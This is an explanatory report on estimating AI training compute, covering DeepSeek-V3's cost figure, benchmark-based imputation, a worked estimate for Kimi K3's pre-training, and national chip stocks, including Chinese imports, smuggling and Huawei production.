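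An analyst who takes the peak speed from one format and the utilisation from the other will get the wrong total. For DeepSeek-V3, combining the 8-bit peak with 35 per cent utilisation would give 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct figure. Chip makers' data sheets can cause a similar error, since they often advertise a higher speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero, which Epoch AI considers relevant only to inference. The uncertainty can be even larger if a developer doesn't state the format. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip, Epoch AI says the missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, avoids mixing formats by using 16-bit speeds throughout when he compares new data centres with the run that produced GPT-4.

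Epoch AI counts a less precise operation the same as a more precise one, and DeepSeek's tests suggest that this is reasonable here. Before the main run, DeepSeek's engineers trained models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters in both formats, and found that 8-bit arithmetic reduced accuracy by less than 0.25 per cent. This matters for comparing countries because 8-bit operations use fewer resources, so the same stock of chips can support a larger run if its owner can make 8-bit training work.

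However, DeepSeek seems to have needed so few chip-hours mainly because its model required far fewer operations, rather than because of lower precision. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s, between 11 and 12 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, and its operation count was larger by about the same factor. Both runs therefore performed roughly 1.2 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. The 8-bit arithmetic may still have helped DeepSeek match Meta's rate despite the slower links.

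### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek also estimated that the run cost $5.576 million, by multiplying the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800. Besides pre-training, the total includes a combined 124,000 hours for teaching the model to handle longer passages and for post-training. The cost estimate adds no information about compute because it is calculated from the chip-hours.

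The figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, uses a market price of about $30,000 for an H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, 11 times the published figure, not counting buildings or electricity. The article also notes that the technical report had 139 authors and that DeepSeek used another of its models to generate some of the training data. It puts the cost of running the company for a year closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million.

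Early readers could find this context. Willison's blog post *deepseek v3*, published on the day of the release, gave the price as an estimate, next to the number of chip-hours and a comparison with Llama. But as the number spread, people stopped mentioning what it excluded. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, and public attention turned to the company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Nearly two years later, a podcast episode from the non-profit 80,000 Hours still attached the "just $6 million" to the January release, although the figure was for V3 and left out the extra training that produced R1.

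A newcomer with $6 million could perhaps have rented the chips for one successful run, provided it already had DeepSeek's design, data and software and made no expensive mistakes, but many people took the figure to mean that a newcomer could reach the frontier for that sum. Interconnects described the annual budgets of American AI companies as approaching or exceeding $10 billion, which is well over a thousand times as much, but this compares a whole year's spending with the chip rental for one run. The gap between single runs was much smaller. At the same $2 an hour, the chip time for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". On these figures, DeepSeek's final run was probably four to eleven times cheaper than its American rivals' runs.

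## How is it estimated when the developer discloses little?

Few developers publish as much about a run as DeepSeek did. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but it labelled only nine estimates "high-precision". For most of those nine, the developer had published the number of parameters and training tokens, or the total compute itself. Fourteen estimates were "low-precision", mostly because Epoch AI had worked them out from a remark about cost, partial details of the hardware or benchmark scores. The other ten were "speculative", and eight of these had no figure, only a judgement that the run probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

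None of the nine high-precision estimates was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but three of the four Chinese models on the list had one. The less precise estimates in a comparison of the two countries were therefore mostly for American models. At least one leading Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has since become less open. It announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and released the weights and a 47-page technical report, but did not publish the number of training tokens or the chip-hours.

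### Partial reports and open weights

A partial technical report typically describes the design of the network and leaves out the amount of training text. The analyst knows the parameter count N in the formula 6 × N × D but has to guess the token count D, often by using the figure from the developer's previous model. But developers change this figure from one model to the next. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens. K2 had already been trained on 15.5 trillion, so an analyst who assumed the same total for K2.5 would have estimated about half the true compute.

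A token count taken from another company may also represent a different amount of text, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model trained partly on Korean, reports 12.5 trillion tokens of training text. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens, at least a fifth more, under any of the other tokenizers in its comparison.

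If a developer releases the weights, anyone can count the parameters and check the advertised size. The model card for K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, 92 of which have 896 experts each. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model efficiently, each expert consists of three grids of numbers measuring 3,584 by 3,072. The experts therefore contain

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters

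Each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, which uses 48.6 billion of the experts' 2.72 trillion parameters. K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, so the parts of the network that every token passes through must hold the other 55.6 billion. Adding 55.6 billion to 2.72 trillion gives 2.78 trillion, which is K3's published total. The published active and total counts therefore agree with each other and with the design, which leaves little doubt about K3's N.

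D can't be estimated from the weights in the same way, because training changes the values of the parameters but not their number. The file is the same size after 1 trillion tokens as after 50 trillion. Scaling laws don't give a reliable estimate either. Hoffmann and colleagues found an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 640 billion tokens for K2's 32 billion active parameters, but Moonshot used 24 times as many. Developers often train well past the optimum because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

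### Remarks, prices and clusters

Executives sometimes mention what a run cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and Epoch AI turned this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. An almost tenfold range is typical of this kind of evidence, because the analyst has to guess the exact sum, the price of a chip-hour and the utilisation, and the errors multiply.

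Sometimes a developer compares the compute used in one run with that used in another. The American company Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, so Epoch AI applied the percentage to its own estimate and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate therefore carries over to this figure. Epoch AI then raised the result to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, because Inflection had reported using that much compute for an earlier model that scored lower.

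Some cost figures circulate without a clear origin. In November 2025 the press reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, cost $4.6 million to train. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as saying that this "is not an official number" and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost. At $2 an hour, $4.6 million would rent 2.3 million chip-hours. H800s at 35 per cent utilisation would perform 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, close to the 3.0 × 10^24 calculated from K2's published parameter and token counts. The figure may therefore have been about right for K2's pre-training. But someone may equally have calculated it from K2's published details, in which case the match is no evidence of what Moonshot spent.

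Remarks about a model's size are also hard to use. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, cites the chief executive of Cursor, a maker of programming software, as saying that Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. scaling01 has to guess which versions he meant. The figure is presumably a total, but the formula uses active parameters, which make up 3.1 per cent of the total in K2 and 5.5 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. At those shares, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters could have between about 46 billion and 83 billion active parameters.

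The speed and price of a model in use are also evidence of how many active parameters it has. To produce a token, the chips have to read those parameters from memory, so a model with fewer of them can usually run faster and more cheaply. But estimating size from speed is risky. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each, according to its model card. An outsider who assumed 8 bits would expect the chips to read twice as much data per parameter, and would infer half the true number of parameters. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's notes on the technical report, also mentions a draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead for the large one to check together. This speeds up the output without changing the large model's size.

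Price is weaker evidence than speed because it includes the seller's profit or loss. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that K3 scored four points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one coding test at 38 per cent of the cost. That percentage depends on how many tokens each model generated and the price per token, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5 is 2.6 times as large. An outsider could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three about the number of active parameters, and would still know nothing about the number of training tokens.

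Reports about the training cluster are more useful, especially if the developer describes the run itself. Epoch AI estimated Grok-3's training compute from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and labelled the estimate high-precision. It also used hardware and duration for GPT-4, but labelled that estimate low-precision. Press reports more often describe the chips a company can use than the chips it used for one model. Some of the company's chips will be serving customers or running experiments, and counts of a whole country's chips have the same problem.

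### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes nothing useful about a model or its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on MMLU, on a set of hard science questions called GPQA, and on other tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It includes only models that got at least as much performance from their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family, because the closed models were probably at least that efficient. It then reads the closed model's compute off each curve and takes the median across the tests.

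Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the missing values. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP; the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 times the true figure. These errors were measured on models whose developers disclose their compute. The errors for companies that disclose nothing could be larger, and nobody outside those companies can measure them.

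The method overestimated the training compute of all three Chinese models in the check, by factors of 4.6, 1.9 and 1.1. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the method also overestimated one of the Llama 3 models by a factor of 3.2. But we would expect overestimates if Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, had learned to get more from each operation or had tuned their models to familiar tests. In either case, the advantage would raise the compute estimates and make the gap between the two countries' runs look smaller than it is.

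The method also becomes less reliable as training techniques improve. A newer model may need much less compute to reach a given score than the older models used to fit the curve, in which case the curve overestimates its compute. For this reason, Epoch AI did not impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models. It also excluded reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering and their scores may relate differently to training compute.

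Kimi K3 is newer and is a reasoning model. scaling01 used its early benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Grok-3 scores 138.7, and Epoch AI puts its compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who estimated K3's compute by comparing its score with those of early 2025 models would conclude that it took more compute than Grok-3. That estimate would be at least 15 times the compute calculated from K3's parameters and any likely number of tokens.

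Outside estimates for the same model can differ widely. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, apparently based on benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate about 60 times as high.

Compute figures imputed from test scores can't help show whether compute predicts capability. Suppose an analyst fits a curve of scores against compute, then uses it to estimate the compute behind a closed model that scores 80 per cent. If the analyst adds that model to a chart of scores against compute, its point will lie exactly on the curve, however much compute the developer really used. A chart with many such points would seem to show a very close relationship, but only because the analyst assumed one when estimating the compute. Using a different test for the chart helps only a little, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

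The same problem can arise less obviously. Epoch AI raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 because the model scored well, and judged that GPT-4.1 had passed 10^25 FLOP partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5. Scores also affect which models Epoch AI lists, because it looked for large models from lesser-known developers by searching leaderboards for models that scored as well as known large ones. A poor model trained with 10^25 FLOP might never be listed, and its absence would make compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is.

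Imputed figures are safer for questions that don't involve scores. When Epoch AI compared how fast compute has grown in China and elsewhere, it imputed the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept these figures out of its main data set because they were more speculative, but found that adding them to the analysis did not noticeably change the main results.

### Kimi K3, worked through

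Moonshot disclosed more about K2, K3's predecessor. InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens and training on H800 chips. K3's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the parameters. Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the total tokens or the chip-hours, according to a detailed account of the training on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pre-training"). NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed". Neither Epoch AI nor any other research group appears to have published an estimate of K3's compute.

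The operation count needs one assumption, the number of tokens. A reasonable low figure is 20 trillion, because K2 saw 15.5 trillion and a developer that more than triples the active parameters is unlikely to reduce the text. For a high figure, suppose that Moonshot kept K2's ratio of about 480 tokens per active parameter, which would give K3 about 50 trillion. Both ends are guesses, and nothing Moonshot has published rules out a number outside them. They give

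6 × 104.2 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

6 × 104.2 billion × 50 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, which could matter for a model that handles passages of a million tokens. According to Diogenes, Moonshot trained K3 in four stages, with passages growing from 8,000 tokens to a million. In 24 of K3's 93 layers, each token is compared with all the earlier ones. The rest use a method whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention in those 24 layers adds roughly 2 per cent to the compute estimate for passages of 8,000 tokens, but more than doubles it for passages of a million. DeepSeek used less than 5 per cent of V3's chip-hours for longer passages and post-training together. If Moonshot used a similarly small share for the longest passages, including attention would probably raise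 the estimate by less than 10 per cent.

Post-training could add more compute. genaiassembling reports that Moonshot trained nine teacher models and then trained one model to imitate them. Moonshot also created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated computer environments in which a model can attempt tasks, for training and evaluation. If every sandbox was used for training and the model produced 50,000 tokens in each, generating those tokens and training on them would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of a mid-range pre-training run. With 500,000 tokens per sandbox, post-training would take as much compute as pre-training. Moonshot has not published the actual number of tokens, so the estimates here cover only pre-training.

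An estimate can be cross-checked against the developer's hardware. On 31 July 2026 Reuters summarised a Bloomberg report that Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, was providing it with about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Reuters described them as "a key portion" of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web restated this as Moonshot having trained K3 on 20,000 chips, a considerably stronger claim. The Reuters wording does not specify how many of the chips were used for K3 or for how long, and Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* adds that Moonshot uses them both to train and to run its models.

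The type of chip is also in dispute. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, which have more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Alibaba called this "completely groundless", though it did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips. If the chips are from the same Hopper generation, they could also be H800s, which are as fast as H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or H20s, a much slower version that Nvidia designed for China. The table assumes that all 20,000 chips were used to train K3 for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Moonshot has not confirmed the number or type of chips, or how they were used.

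| Method | Published or reported | Assumed | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation count, low | 104.2 billion active parameters | 20 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Operation count, high | 104.2 billion active parameters | 50 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, if as fast as H100s | About 20,000 chips | 989 trillion FLOP/s peak, 90 days, 35% utilisation | 5.4 × 10^25 |
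| Hardware, if H20s | About 20,000 chips | 148 trillion FLOP/s peak, 90 days, 35% utilisation | 8.1 × 10^24 |

The two methods can give consistent estimates. K3 would have taken 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP at the middle of the token range. At H100 speed, 20,000 chips would finish that in about 33 days, and about 7,400 chips would finish it in 90. Wallstreetcn's guess that Moonshot had thousands of Hopper-equivalent chips fits the second case. But 20,000 H20s would need more than seven months, so if Alibaba's chips are H20s, Moonshot probably did much of the training elsewhere or used fewer tokens.

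Moonshot reportedly did train elsewhere. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* summarises an article in The Information, a technology news site. According to that article, the training hardware for K3 included chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, pooled from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to run the finished model. The fastest Blackwell chips have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so 3,000 of them at 35 per cent utilisation could complete 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The Alibaba cluster may therefore have done little of the pre-training. The cluster's reported size makes a run of this scale believable but is poor evidence of the run's exact size.

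### Combining the estimates

Each unknown in these calculations multiplies the result, so it makes sense to combine the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The midpoint of two figures on this scale is the square root of their product. For the low and high operation counts, the midpoint is 2.0 × 10^25, a factor of 1.6 from each. An ordinary average gives too much weight to the larger figure. The ordinary average of the two hardware estimates is 3.1 × 10^25, almost four times the lower one but more than half the higher one. Their logarithmic midpoint is 2.1 × 10^25, a factor of 2.6 from each.

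The training duration and chip utilisation in the hardware estimate are also uncertain. Suppose the duration could be half or double the assumed 90 days, and the utilisation could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than the product of the separate ones. Its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the separate factors. With the factor of 2.6 for the chip type, this gives a combined factor of 3.4, or a range from about 6 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Treating the chip type this way is crude, because the chips are either fast or slow and no Hopper chip has a speed midway between the two.

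A standard way to merge two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its logarithmic error. The operation count, which relies on the parameters and a guess about the tokens, then gets almost 90 per cent of the weight. The hardware reports therefore add almost nothing, leaving the merged estimate at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and reducing the error factor only from 1.6 to 1.5. Because the token count is a guess, a wider range is more appropriate. K3's pre-training probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and plausibly anything from 1 to 4 × 10^25. The central estimate is about six times DeepSeek-V3's compute and close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

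Knowing the number of training tokens would narrow this range most, leaving an error of perhaps 10 or 15 per cent in pre-training compute, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. Knowing both the chip-hours and the type of chip would leave only the utilisation uncertain, by a factor of about 1.4. Settling whether Alibaba supplied H200s would help much less, because the hardware estimate would still be uncertain by a factor of 2.2, even if every chip in the cluster had worked on K3.

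### Reasons to understate or overstate

Developers choose what to publish, and they can gain from a compute figure that is too low or too high. A low figure makes a company look efficient, as the $5.6 million figure did for DeepSeek. A figure below 10^25 FLOP would also avoid the EU's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A high figure can persuade investors, customers and recruits that a company is at the frontier. Moonshot AI introduced K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* as "the world's first open 3T-class model", which draws attention to the model's total parameters, 27 times the number active for any one token.

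Disclosing hardware can also create legal risks for developers that use restricted chips. The United States doesn't allow companies to sell Nvidia's most powerful chips to China without a licence. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the alleged purchases as a breach of Chinese import controls as well. If the allegation is true, an honest account of Kimi K3's hardware could get Moonshot into trouble with both governments.

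Chinese developers now also have a reason to keep quiet about chips they rent abroad, because renting them recently became riskier. On 6 November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that American law did not restrict cloud providers from selling computing to Chinese companies. Later that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on remote access. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot then dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

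Documents can also become less informative after people ask about them. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing records, seen by Bloomberg, for a contract under which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the records and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Even if accurate, the records would reveal little about K3, because the contract dates from August, after K3's release. At the usual eight chips per server, the contract covers 256 chips, which could perform less than a tenth of K3's estimated training compute in 90 days.

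The other parties also have interests. Alibaba denied supplying a particular type of chip, which matters for export controls, but did not address the number of chips. American officials who want stricter controls have a reason to emphasise Chinese access to banned hardware. A developer's silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish less about their models than Moonshot does, even though they can buy Nvidia's best chips legally.

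Some disclosed figures are easier to check than others. Anyone with the weights could expose a false parameter count within hours, but a false token count could go unnoticed for years if the developer kept the chip-hours secret. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Stan. Its prospectus may reveal more about its computing than the technical report did, because a prospectus usually has to describe a company's main costs and suppliers, and false statements in one can bring legal penalties.

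## What can a country's chips and data centres reveal about the runs it can make?

Analysts can estimate the compute used to train a single model, such as Kimi K3, from what is known about that model. They can also take all the AI chips a country's companies can use and calculate the largest run those chips could support. This gives an upper limit, not an estimate of any actual run. It is useful when developers disclose little, because company accounts, customs records and electricity demand provide evidence of the chips.

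### From a stock of chips to a ceiling

A country's stock is the number of chips its companies have made or imported, minus exports and chips that have broken down. The chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The ceiling for a single run is then

C = stock in H100e × share one developer can gather × peak FLOP/s of an H100 × seconds × utilisation

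ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about China and technology, puts the stock available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100e, including chips they rent abroad. Suppose one developer could use all of them for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation, as in the hardware estimates for K3. The run would reach

2.8 million × 989 trillion × 7.8 million seconds × 0.35 ≈ 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP

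That is nearly 400 times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that K3's pre-training probably took. The gap is wide because a national stock has many owners and most of the chips are used for other work. The table below subtracts some of these uses one at a time. The shares are hypothetical, although the equal split between customers and research resembles OpenAI's in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

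| Chips available for the run | H100e | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole national stock | 2.8 million | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| One developer with a tenth of the stock | 280,000 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| The same developer, with half its chips serving customers | 140,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| The same developer, with four-fifths of the remainder running experiments | 28,000 | 7.5 × 10^25 |

Even the figure in the last row is almost four times K3's estimated compute. A real developer may have much less than a tenth of the country's chips, or chips that are poor at training. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that Huawei's AI chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year. But they thought the chips probably could not produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference,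 and large Huawei clusters had a history of low utilisation.

The ceiling is closer to actual runs when it is calculated for one company instead of a country. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days on the same assumptions. Its model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 30 per cent of that, and the company probably had fewer chips then.

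A national ceiling can rule out claims about secret or unannounced runs only when the claimed runs are very large. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range for China's chip stock is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, which puts the ceiling between 5 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

### How outsiders count chips

Most counts of AI chips start with sales, because only a few companies design leading AI chips and many of them publish accounts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a database that Epoch AI built from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's later article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. It estimates that about 16 million of these were running by then, assuming that chips start operating three months after sale.

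Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* uses company accounts, capital spending and evidence about individual data centres to assign chips to owners, because sales figures alone don't show which country has them. By this count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI says its data are weaker for the years before 2023 and cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which leaves out every Chinese chip maker except Huawei. ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 H100 equivalents to the other Chinese makers, more than a fifth of all Chinese-designed chips.

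The company that owns chips is often not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so Epoch AI published separate estimates for users in September 2026. These cover five American developers, of which xAI had the least computing power and OpenAI the most, at 1.74 million H100e. OpenAI's total is more than 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's count for all of China. The data set includes no Chinese developers, so it can't be used to compare Moonshot or DeepSeek with an American rival.

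Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives OpenAI's figure from the company's disclosure that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year OpenAI added the various Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, then divided the power by what each type needs. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The 90 per cent range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e, and it is this wide mainly because it is unclear whether the disclosed power includes cooling and which mix of chips OpenAI uses.

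Epoch AI also estimated how many chips OpenAI had from its spending on cloud computing and chip rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, almost a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable than these estimates because its main source is a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic's capacity to investors.

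Data centres provide a check on such claims because large ones are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and cooling equipment, while permits and power connections indicate how much electricity the site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. News reports widely describe the campus as built for Anthropic. This makes Epoch AI's total of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic believable, since the company also rents many chips from Google and others.

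Electricity is only a rough guide to computing power. Epoch AI's conversion gives about 945 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips but 754 for Trainium2, so an observer who mistook one for the other would be wrong by about a quarter. The error could be larger in China, where a building might contain smuggled Nvidia chips, older legal ones or several Chinese types. Satellite images also cannot show whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

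Another method is to list individual clusters, as the study of more than 500 AI supercomputers did. Such a list helps track the largest systems, but it is a poor basis for comparing countries if companies in one announce their clusters and companies in the other have reasons not to.

### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk divides China's supply into four parts:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range (H100e) |
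|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A second writer for ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power China's AI industry would need to train and run its models and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers did not compare results until both had finished. The agreement is reassuring but could be luck, since the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

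An official Chinese figure is probably lower than ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a speech, published on the website of China's National Data Administration, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

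Legal imports are the best documented part of China's chip supply, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. H20s provide nearly half of the legally imported computing power. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them, each with only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of an H200. The H20's fast memory makes it good at running models, so it adds more to China's capacity for inference than to its capacity for large training runs. The 116,000 imported H800s, the type that DeepSeek used for V3, are probably more useful for those runs.

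Chip imports could have grown considerably after the United States approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, but 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. A count of data-centre chips would leave these cards out because they are made mainly for gaming and design.

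Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Cases alleged in indictments and news reports add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It allowed for a share between 10 and 80 per cent, so the same known cases could fit totals that differ by a factor of eight.

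Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate from the number of sellers in China and the amounts they handled. It came to about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the known cases, but its range was even wider. Trade statistics also suggest large volumes. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

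Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise China's total stock only from 2.8 million to about 3.0 million H100e. It is less clear how many smuggled chips can be used in a large training run, because Nvidia would not service any that failed.

### What limits China's own production

Many of the chips that China counts as its own contain foreign parts. Huawei designed more than three-quarters of the Chinese stock, measured in H100e. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made more than 2 million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) that went to Huawei despite export controls. Huawei's 910B chip uses one such die and its 910C uses two. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs that ChinaTalk counts would therefore contain 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have made most of them. TSMC has since stopped supplying the customer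 involved, and Epoch AI, in a study of Huawei's production, assumes that Huawei will use up its foreign stockpile in 2026.

Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that can't buy the most advanced production machines. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's dies worked, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's. Larger dies fail more often because each has more area for defects. This is probably why Huawei reduced the dies in its newest chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. If half of the larger dies worked and defects were spread evenly, about 66 per cent of the smaller ones would work.

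Memory is currently the tighter limit. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, only 240,000 will have HBM made in China. Another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 will have slower memory, and Huawei designed them for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. These chips will make up more than two-fifths of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce that year but will probably add little to China's capacity for training.

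Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in the same year. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100e. Expectations have changed quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, "double the highest public estimates", but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did produce that many. The Council had calculated that even then Huawei would have only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

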